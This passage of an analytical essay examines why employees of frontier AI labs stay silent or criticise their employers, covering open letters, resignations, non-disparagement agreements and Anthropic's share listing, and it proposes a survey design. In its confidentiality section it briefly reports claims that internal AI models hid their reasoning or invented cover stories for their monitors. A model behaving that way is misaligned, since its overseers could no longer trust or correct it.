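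The signers openly criticized the people who legally controlled the company, so the letter was literally public dissent. But they were also siding with a leader whom nearly all their colleagues supported and protecting their chance to sell shares. Both loyalty and money gave them reason to sign, so the letter can't show which mattered more. Fear of standing out may have mattered too, since more than nine in ten employees signed. And because the signers were threatening to leave, they may have been loyal to Altman and each other more than to OpenAI as an organization.

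When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After reporters published the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take vested equity from anyone and released most former employees from the promise.

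If utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, losing 85% of one's wealth lowers utility by 1.90, almost three times as much as losing half of it (0.69). Kokotajlo must have valued his freedom to criticize very highly, or the extra money very little. Former colleagues who signed may have been content with OpenAI, or may have shared his doubts but been less willing to give up money for the right to voice them.

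In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six of the 13 withheld their names, according to The Hill. The signers asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish critics by holding back vested benefits. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organization. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

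### Resignations and military contracts in early 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted by Gizmodo, he described seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, so it is hard to tell how far he was accusing the company. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month with a more specific complaint. In a *New York Times* essay, she objected to the company's approach to advertising in ChatGPT.

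A dispute over military work then led to dissent on a larger scale. Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the two sides failed to agree, the government canceled Anthropic's contracts and labeled it a "supply-chain risk". *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI quickly made its own deal, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected.

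Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. The signers accused the government of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Similarly, an employee who doubts a decision at her own company may assume that her colleagues support it, and a public list of names can show her how many don't.

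Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the Pentagon deal. According to Nolan, she said that spying on Americans without a judge's oversight and letting weapons kill without a person's approval were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in a court filing. They were helping a competitor, which would be odd if they identified only with their own companies. They may have identified more with AI researchers as a profession, the kind of larger group that Anvari's model describes. But they argued that punishing Anthropic would make the whole American industry less competitive, so they could also have been protecting their own employers.

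In April, more than 560 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. More than 20 of them were directors, vice presidents or senior DeepMind researchers. The signers warned that on classified projects, harmful uses could occur without employees knowing.

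Google's staff had some reason to think a letter could work. In 2018, employees' objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the military used AI to analyze aerial surveillance images. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, and the project continued.

### A petition that two employers endorsed

The signers of the petition "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, wanted governments to have tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The petition had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

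An unofficial copy of the petition's signature list, made on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), has 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The names at the top include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition.

Even so, 267 signers, or 24%, did not give their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. Others worked for companies that had not endorsed the petition, or may have signed before their employer said anything.

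Signing was also less common than the headlines suggest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab had signed as of that first evening. Trask divided the number of signers at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

By that estimate, about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed a petition that their chief executive had signed. Few of them can have feared punishment for agreeing with him. Many may not have heard of the petition yet, and the organizers seem to have focused on senior people. Most people also don't sign public statements, even safe ones, so an employee who hasn't spoken isn't necessarily holding anything back.

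### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon attacked the AI companies more directly when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reported that he also urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that people had been saying similar things for years. But Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

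Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He presented this as a reason to believe him, because he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticized just as harshly.

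The headline called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pushing ahead. He was accusing the labs of recklessness in a publicly known race, which is closer to public dissent than to revealing hidden wrongdoing.

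Afterwards, two people who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right that staff believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks called Coxon's thread "very worth reading" and wrote that AI developers' staff think their technology could cause human extinction. He said he was writing in a personal capacity and worked on safety at Anthropic because he hoped to make extinction less likely.

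Both men confirmed the danger, but neither repeated the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger even said the company was trying its best. An outsider might find his estimate more alarming than anything Coxon wrote, but he was not contradicting Anthropic's leaders, who also describe the technology as dangerous.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs.

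### Objections that changed company policy

Some employees got results without leaving. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticized, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the internal politics using messages from the company's Slack.

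Employees also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. A company spokesperson instead attributed its positions to how quickly its technology was advancing. Political pressure on AI companies was also growing, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved.

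These researchers were unusually hard to replace. Curi reports that the most sought-after of them had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, favorable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post their opinions. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep such people. An office manager who opposed the same donation would have had much less leverage.

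OpenAI also fired three employees on October 1 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took this as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent was limited. If the allegation was true, OpenAI may have been punishing a leak rather than an opinion. But colleagues who didn't know the details might have become more cautious about voicing opinions as well as about leaking.

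### Who criticized whom, and from where

The table shows what is known about each episode. "Own employer" indicates whether people were criticizing the company they worked for or had just left.

| Episode | Still employed? | Aimed at own employer? | Employer's position | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter for Altman, 2023 | Yes | At its board, on behalf of its chief executive | Board gave way | Share sale pending |
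| Kokotajlo, 2024 | No | Yes | OpenAI later dropped the terms he refused | Risked about 85% of family wealth, but kept it |
| Right to warn, 2024 | Some | Yes, and at other labs | OpenAI defended its record | Signers wanted protection for vested equity |
| Sharma, February 2026 | No | Partly | No immediate comment | Unknown |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | No | Yes | OpenAI went ahead with advertising | Unknown |
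| "We Will Not Be Divided", early 2026 | Yes | At its leaders and the government | OpenAI made a Pentagon deal | Unknown |
| Kalinowski, March 2026 | No | Yes | OpenAI had made the deal she opposed | Unknown |
| Google letter, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Google was reportedly close to a deal | Unknown |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Yes | Mostly not | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Unknown |
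| Coxon, September 2026 | No | Yes, and at OpenAI | No immediate comment | Left before vesting at Anthropic, kept OpenAI equity |
| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Yes | Partly | Anthropic's leaders voiced similar worries | Unknown |
| Robinson, by October 2026 | No | Yes | OpenAI said it was strengthening controls | Unknown |

The people who most clearly accused their own employer of acting wrongly had all left it. Attachment or fear of being fired may keep people quiet until they leave. People who conclude that their employer is acting wrongly may also not want to stay. In either case, these critics may have stopped identifying with the lab well before they criticized it.

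The last column is mostly empty, so we cannot tell whether public critics are richer than their silent colleagues or have sold more of their shares. Kokotajlo's and Coxon's finances are the best known because they gave up equity or expected to, which made their stories newsworthy. A critic who waited for every share to vest would attract less attention.

### Is it dissent if the employer agrees?

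Dissent can be principled in Jill Graham's sense even if the employer approves of it. Many signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were dissenting from a race they thought was dangerous. But if their company had endorsed the petition, signing it was hardly public criticism of the company. People who identify with their employer find public criticism hard because it risks disloyalty, and an Anthropic employee who signed alongside Amodei took little of that risk.

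The wording also let people with different opinions sign. Marks said that many lab staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the petition's intent, while Wildeford had found that signers didn't want a pause. Both could be right about the people they knew. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement conflicted. It is therefore hard to tell from a signature whether the signer thinks her own lab is doing something wrong.

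Some comments went further than the petition. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building AI smarter than humans, with no known way to control it, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Both signed their names while working for companies doing that work. But only 70 of the 1,134 signers on the first day's list left a comment, and many of those 70 blamed competition between companies or countries.

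The military letters are better evidence of dissent because employees were pressing their leaders to turn down business the leaders seemed to want. Nearly 900 people signed "We Will Not Be Divided" without their companies' endorsement. Employees may see military work as a betrayal of what their lab stands for, and racing to build powerful AI as part of its mission. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are also easier to recognize as wrong than a release date that may be too early.

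### Do senior staff worry more?

Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This seems to contradict Kennedy's finding that people of higher rank see less wrong with their organization. The petition's list of chief scientists and co-founders also makes it hard to believe that high rank keeps people from seeing the dangers of AI.

But worrying about a technology is different from objecting to what one's own organization does with it. An executive can believe that AI might end civilization and that her lab is handling the danger as well as anyone could. Kennedy's participants judged their own group's decisions, so her research predicts only that senior people will judge their lab's decisions less harshly, which is consistent with Marks's statement.

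Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, criticized the AI race in general, and his own lab only as one of several taking part in it. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. Little more than a week earlier, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan. Pachocki favored voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

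Selection may also explain why senior staff are more worried, since people who already feared AI founded some of the labs, joined early and rose to the top. If so, their concern came before their rank and is little evidence of how rank affects people. Senior staff may also know more about the most capable unreleased models. Marks was giving his own impression, but employees of several leading AI companies said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

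Coxon's case fits the research on length of service better than the research on rank. Newer employees have tended to favor external whistleblowing, and he had been at Anthropic for four months. He had also worked for OpenAI for most of the previous three years and criticized it only after leaving. One person's history can't establish a pattern, but his is consistent with the idea that people find it easier to attack an organization before they identify with it or after they leave.

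The experiments by Ashokkumar and colleagues suggested that loyal members would join public criticism more readily than start it. Hubinger and Marks may be examples, since they posted their warnings after Coxon's had spread around the world. But both had already signed the July petition, so they weren't new critics, and they may just have wanted to explain to a large audience a subject they knew well.

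### Contracts and confidentiality

A non-disparagement agreement, such as the one OpenAI used in its exit terms, bars employees from criticizing the company, even when their opinions rest on public facts. An employee bound only by a confidentiality agreement could call her lab reckless, but could not describe the failed test that convinced her. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objected to both kinds of agreement, saying that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns, except to the very companies" that might be ignoring them.

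In November 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with such agreements, which legally limited what they could say. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered the same complaint. Strong identification with an employer is presumably not what silences people who ask to be released from an agreement.

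If confidentiality were the main obstacle, employees would probably give general warnings in public and details only in private, which is roughly what has happened. Kalinowski criticized a deal that the press had already covered, Hubinger gave a probability, and Coxon described a race. The more specific claims about unreleased models came from unnamed people. More than two dozen sources told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their accounts included claims that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented cover stories for the people monitoring them.

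Attachment could produce the same pattern, because an employee who wants to protect her lab's reputation would also keep embarrassing details to herself. When OpenAI released its former employees from their promises in 2024, anyone who had kept quiet only because of the promise could speak, which could help separate the two explanations. The right-to-warn letter appeared within weeks, but it had only 13 signers, some of them from other labs. Confidentiality still applied, however, so those who stayed silent may not have done so out of attachment.

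### Fear of losing money and work

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept silent in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity or vesting.

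This survey should carry little weight. An agency published it on its blog, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than staff at the leading labs. The question also combined safety with capability and accuracy, so someone who didn't correct an exaggerated sales claim would count the same as someone who hid a dangerous test result. And it was about meetings, where employees are generally less exposed than in public.

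Still, the answers fit the economic explanation for silence. These workers worried about their equity almost as much as about their future in the industry, and both would matter less to someone who had already sold shares and could afford to retire.

However, the survey could not have detected the kind of silence that Kennedy and Bénabou describe. Someone who has persuaded herself that a decision was fine would truthfully answer that she had never suppressed a concern. Respondents may also blame a fear of blacklisting rather than admit that they did not want to feel like traitors.

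In the terms of Akerlof and Kranton's model, an anonymous critic avoids most retaliation but still suffers from acting against her identity, because she knows what she has done. The people who spoke to Mills without giving their names, like the six anonymous signers in 2024, were evidently willing to accept that. Fear of how others would react more likely kept them from speaking openly. Some might also have wanted to keep their colleagues' respect, which is partly a matter of belonging.

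### Influence, agreement and the decision to stay

An employee who hopes to change her lab from inside has a reason to avoid attacking it publicly that is unrelated to her self-image. She may think that her managers will stop inviting her to meetings if they expect to read about them in the newspaper. The success of OpenAI's researchers makes her hope of changing the lab more reasonable than it would be at most companies, and a sympathetic manager may make a public complaint seem unnecessary. This explanation also fits the study of nurses, in which those who identified strongly with their organization spoke up more than those who identified weakly, if they felt they had a lot of control.

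The belief that less careful rivals would take over gives staff another reason to stay, but it is harder to check than the hope of changing decisions from inside. An employee can check that hope by listing the decisions she has changed. Her private objections may be doing more good than a resignation would if she can name several, but if she can't name any after two years, she may be staying for other reasons, such as friends, interesting work or unvested shares.

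If a lab's most worried employees followed Bengio's advice to leave, it would have fewer people to object internally, and those who remained might find it easier to agree with each other. But if the worried employees stay, their work could do harm by making an unsafe project more capable or more respectable. Which effect is larger depends on how much influence they have, which outsiders can rarely see.

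Many silent employees probably agree with their lab. They may think the risks are small, think their managers are handling them well, or work in a job, such as sales or accounting, that gives them little reason to form an opinion. Some of this agreement will come from careful thought, and some may come from the attachment that makes people give their group the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders could not tell the two apart, and often the employee couldn't either.

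The companies' openness makes the silence harder to interpret. Anthropic told Mills that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold back models "even when it costs us". An employee with similar worries might feel that the company has already said what she would say. She would have something to dissent from only if she disagreed with a particular decision, and she might then need to reveal confidential information to explain why.

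## What has Anthropic's share listing changed for its staff, and what could it show?

Anthropic's listing made most of its staff rich on paper, but so far they have been free to sell only about a tenth of their holdings. The listing is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether money kept them quiet. They should be able to sell much more after the company reports its 2026 results, and researchers could learn a lot from what happens then if they start measuring beforehand.

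### What the staff own

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, when the company had about 5,300 employees. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. The price opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 and fell to $88.30 the next day.

The most reliable figures on staff wealth come from the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the SEC. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), it lists about 1.8 billion stock options, which let employees buy shares for $2.91 on average, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. An option is worth the share price minus the price the employee pays for the share, so at $83 a share the options were worth about $144 billion. The other awards were worth about $91 billion, which brings the total to about $235 billion. At the first day's closing price, the total was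 about $277 billion.

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, gives a similar estimate of $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee. The typical employee has much less, because the earliest hires own far more than others. The investment firm Hill estimated that 598 employees, not counting the founders, had at least $100 million each at the offer price. It also estimated that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, which leaves at least 2,500 with less. If former employees hold some of the awards, current staff own less than this average. Some awards may also be unvested, and employees usually lose those if they leave.

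The largest estimate, $433 billion, comes from *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026). It uses the first day's closing price and includes Anthropic's seven founders, who had about $20 billion each. Fore put the total closer to $350 billion after the price fell to around $88, but the fall alone would have reduced it only to about $390 billion.

Nearly all of this wealth is on paper, but some employees sold part of their shares privately to investors before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. A few of them may already have had enough cash to criticize the company without worrying about money.

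### When they can sell

Companies that list their shares usually make insiders agree not to sell for some time afterwards, an arrangement called a lock-up. Anthropic made an exception for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. On the first day of trading, they could sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported from an amended registration statement.

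MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the limit at 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. An employee with $5 million in shares could have sold about $500,000 worth before tax. No one outside the company knows how many people sold. Traders exchanged 857 million shares that day, but that includes everyone's trades.

The lock-up ends for another 1.3 billion shares in four stages between December 15 and February 2, though these may belong largely to investors. The most important date for staff comes after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, when employees other than the founders can sell another 35% of their stock, according to Fore. If 315 million shares are 10% of these employees' holdings, 35% is about 1.1 billion, roughly two-thirds of the 1.7 billion shares that MarketWatch expects to become sellable then.

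This schedule affects when employees would be likely to change their behavior. Suppose all of an employee's wealth is in Anthropic shares and speaking out would cost her half of whatever she has not sold. Under the logarithmic rule for speaking up, that loss counts as 0.69 before she sells anything, 0.60 after she sells 10% and 0.32 after she sells 45%. If money is what keeps her quiet, the first day of trading would have made little difference, and the larger change would come after the results.

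The founders made nearly $2 billion in the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but people who plan to donate shares still have a reason to protect the share price.

### A public purpose and a vote

Anthropic is still legally committed to its mission. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An employee who thinks the company is acting recklessly can therefore appeal to a commitment its leaders have made to investors as well as staff.

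Employees other than the founders will also receive special shares that have no financial value but carry a vote on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose most of the board. A vote might encourage strongly attached employees to raise concerns internally, as control over their work seemed to do for nurses. It might also make them feel more like owners. Either effect could reduce public criticism even if employees' wealth stayed the same.

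Anthropic's leaders appear to worry that money could weaken the staff's commitment to the mission. Fore (2026) reported in August that the company had begun raising the subject in culture interviews with job candidates. If this screening works, recent hires may care more about the mission than people hired without it would. It may also favor candidates who know what to say.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list of risks for investors warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee who gives the same warning in public is agreeing with the company. The list also includes Dario Amodei's reputation, so the company has told employees that attacking him could lower the value of their own and their colleagues' shares.

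Other parts of the filing give staff more to disagree with. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and made clear that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. An employee who signed the July petition might accept that position, since the signatories wanted rules for everyone. An employee who thinks Anthropic should slow down anyway now has a specific company policy to criticize.

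### OpenAI as a comparison

OpenAI has not listed its shares but appears to be preparing to. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names two law firms working on an OpenAI listing. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic seemed to have filed confidentially before OpenAI, a step that lets regulators comment on a draft in private.

OpenAI's staff have still had chances to sell shares to private investors through sales the company arranged, including one that Altman's firing put in doubt in 2023. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. Some of OpenAI's critics and silent employees may therefore have had a lot of cash well before anyone at Anthropic could sell on the stock market.

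This makes OpenAI a poor example of a lab whose staff cannot sell their shares, but it could still be useful for comparison. If public criticism by staff rises at both labs after Anthropic reports its results, Anthropic's sale date is probably not the main reason. The comparison would be less useful if OpenAI listed at about the same time, or if its staff were keeping quiet to avoid disrupting their own listing.

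### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for silence lead to different expectations about who will speak once staff can sell more shares.

| What affects criticism | People who sell | People who keep their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Money keeps people quiet | Criticize more | Change little |
| Attachment keeps people quiet | Change little | Change little |
| Owning shares deepens attachment | Change little | Criticize less |

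More than one of these explanations could be true, because employees differ. Suppose 1,000 employees sell most of their shares and 1,000 keep them, and 20 people in each group criticized the company in the year before. If 30 sellers and 10 keepers criticize it the following year, the total is still 40. Someone who saw only the total would see no change and attribute that to attachment, even though money had mattered to one group and ownership to the other.

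Financial motives could also reduce criticism just before a sale date. An employee who plans to sell shares in March has a particular reason not to upset investors in February. If she speaks in April, she may only be making criticisms she had postponed, and comparing the months just before and after the sale would exaggerate how much the money had changed her.

Some employees may think that going public betrays Anthropic's founding purpose, and stop identifying with the company. They would then find it easier to criticize, even if they had sold no shares. A rise in criticism after the listing would therefore be weak evidence that money had been holding employees back, unless researchers also knew how strongly employees identified with the company before and after the listing.

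### Early signs

In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the morning of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

Jacob Coxon was the best-known former employee to criticize Anthropic that day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that he spoke outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters, who were demanding a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Coxon had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so the listing cannot have freed him to speak.

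Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and people first. The complaint is about years of growth more than the listing, and at least three of the five people had already left the company. Their account would fit any of the explanations in the table.

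Some of the harshest criticism came from outside Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. His comment is evidence of a split between Anthropic and other people who work on AI safety, but it doesn't help much in judging whether Anthropic's own staff have become more willing to speak up.

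### Why counting critics would mislead

Comparing the number of public critics before and after the main sale date could mislead, because a windfall lets more people leave, and most people who have clearly accused an AI lab of acting wrongly did so after leaving it. Suppose 2% of departing employees publicly criticize the company. If departures rise from 100 to 300 in a year, the number of critics rises from two to six, even though people who leave are no more willing to criticize than before.

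Employees who leave also differ from those who stay, as do those who sell their shares from those who keep them, so comparing the groups would partly show attitudes they already had. If an unhappy employee leaves quietly to retire or start a charity, the company loses a potential critic and nobody records a complaint.

Other events would also make the count harder to interpret. A serious safety incident in the month of the sale could prompt criticism that would have appeared even without the sale. Even if there is no incident, the main sale date falls just after Anthropic reports its results, so staff will get important news about the company at about the same time as they become free to sell. The later sale dates also follow earnings reports.

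So few employees criticize Anthropic publicly that a real change could easily be mistaken for chance. If 10 did so in the six months before the sale date and 20 in the six months after, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the number stayed at 10, no one could tell whether the other employees agreed with the company or kept their doubts to themselves.

### A better test

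Researchers could learn more by surveying the same employees several times, starting before the company reports its results. Unless someone surveyed them before the listing, there is no measure of how attached they were to the company then. But staff still cannot sell most of their shares, so a survey in December or January could serve as the baseline.

That survey could use Mael and Ashforth's six statements to measure identification with the lab, and separate questions to measure belief in its mission. It could also ask how much stock people had, how much had vested and how much they planned to sell. Recording those plans before people sold would help researchers distinguish those who became less attached after selling from those who intended to sell because they were already less attached.

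Survey questions about dissent should separate noticing a problem from speaking about it. Researchers could ask employees whether their lab had made any decision in the past three months that they thought was wrong, and then whether they had told a manager, a regulator, a journalist or the public. If money keeps people quiet, employees who sell their shares should become more willing to voice concerns they already have. If owning shares also makes problems harder to see, employees who keep theirs should be less likely than sellers to say they thought a decision was wrong.

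Some of that decline could be justified, because the lab may have improved. To check, researchers could describe the same safety decision to all employees, randomly telling some that their own lab had made it and others that a competitor had. If people who had kept their shares became more lenient over time toward their own lab but not the competitor, attachment would probably be affecting their judgment.

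The survey would have to be anonymous, and an outside group should run it. Employees could use private codes to link their answers over time without giving their names. Even so, a hiring year, a team and a fortune of more than $100 million might together identify one person. Researchers would have to ask for broad ranges and avoid publishing results for small groups.

Surveying staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the same times would help separate the effect of the sale from the effect of news that reached every lab. Suppose the share of employees with a concern who voice it publicly rises from 4% to 7% at Anthropic and from 4% to 6% at OpenAI. Only one percentage point of Anthropic's increase would then need an explanation specific to Anthropic. DeepMind would be a different kind of comparison because its parent company's shares have traded publicly for years and its staff can already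 sell vested stock.

Comparing staff by hiring year would help too, because people who joined Anthropic early have much more stock than recent hires. But early and recent hires also started with different beliefs. Most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Researchers should therefore examine how much each group changes rather than which is more critical to begin with.

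The fairest comparison may be between employees who joined a few months apart and hold similar beliefs, but have different amounts of vested stock when the sale date arrives. Researchers could compare them by how much they were allowed to sell, which would depend largely on the vesting schedule, rather than by how much they sold, which depends on how they already feel about the company. If those who could sell more became more outspoken while their identification with the company stayed the same, that would be good evidence that money had been holding them back.
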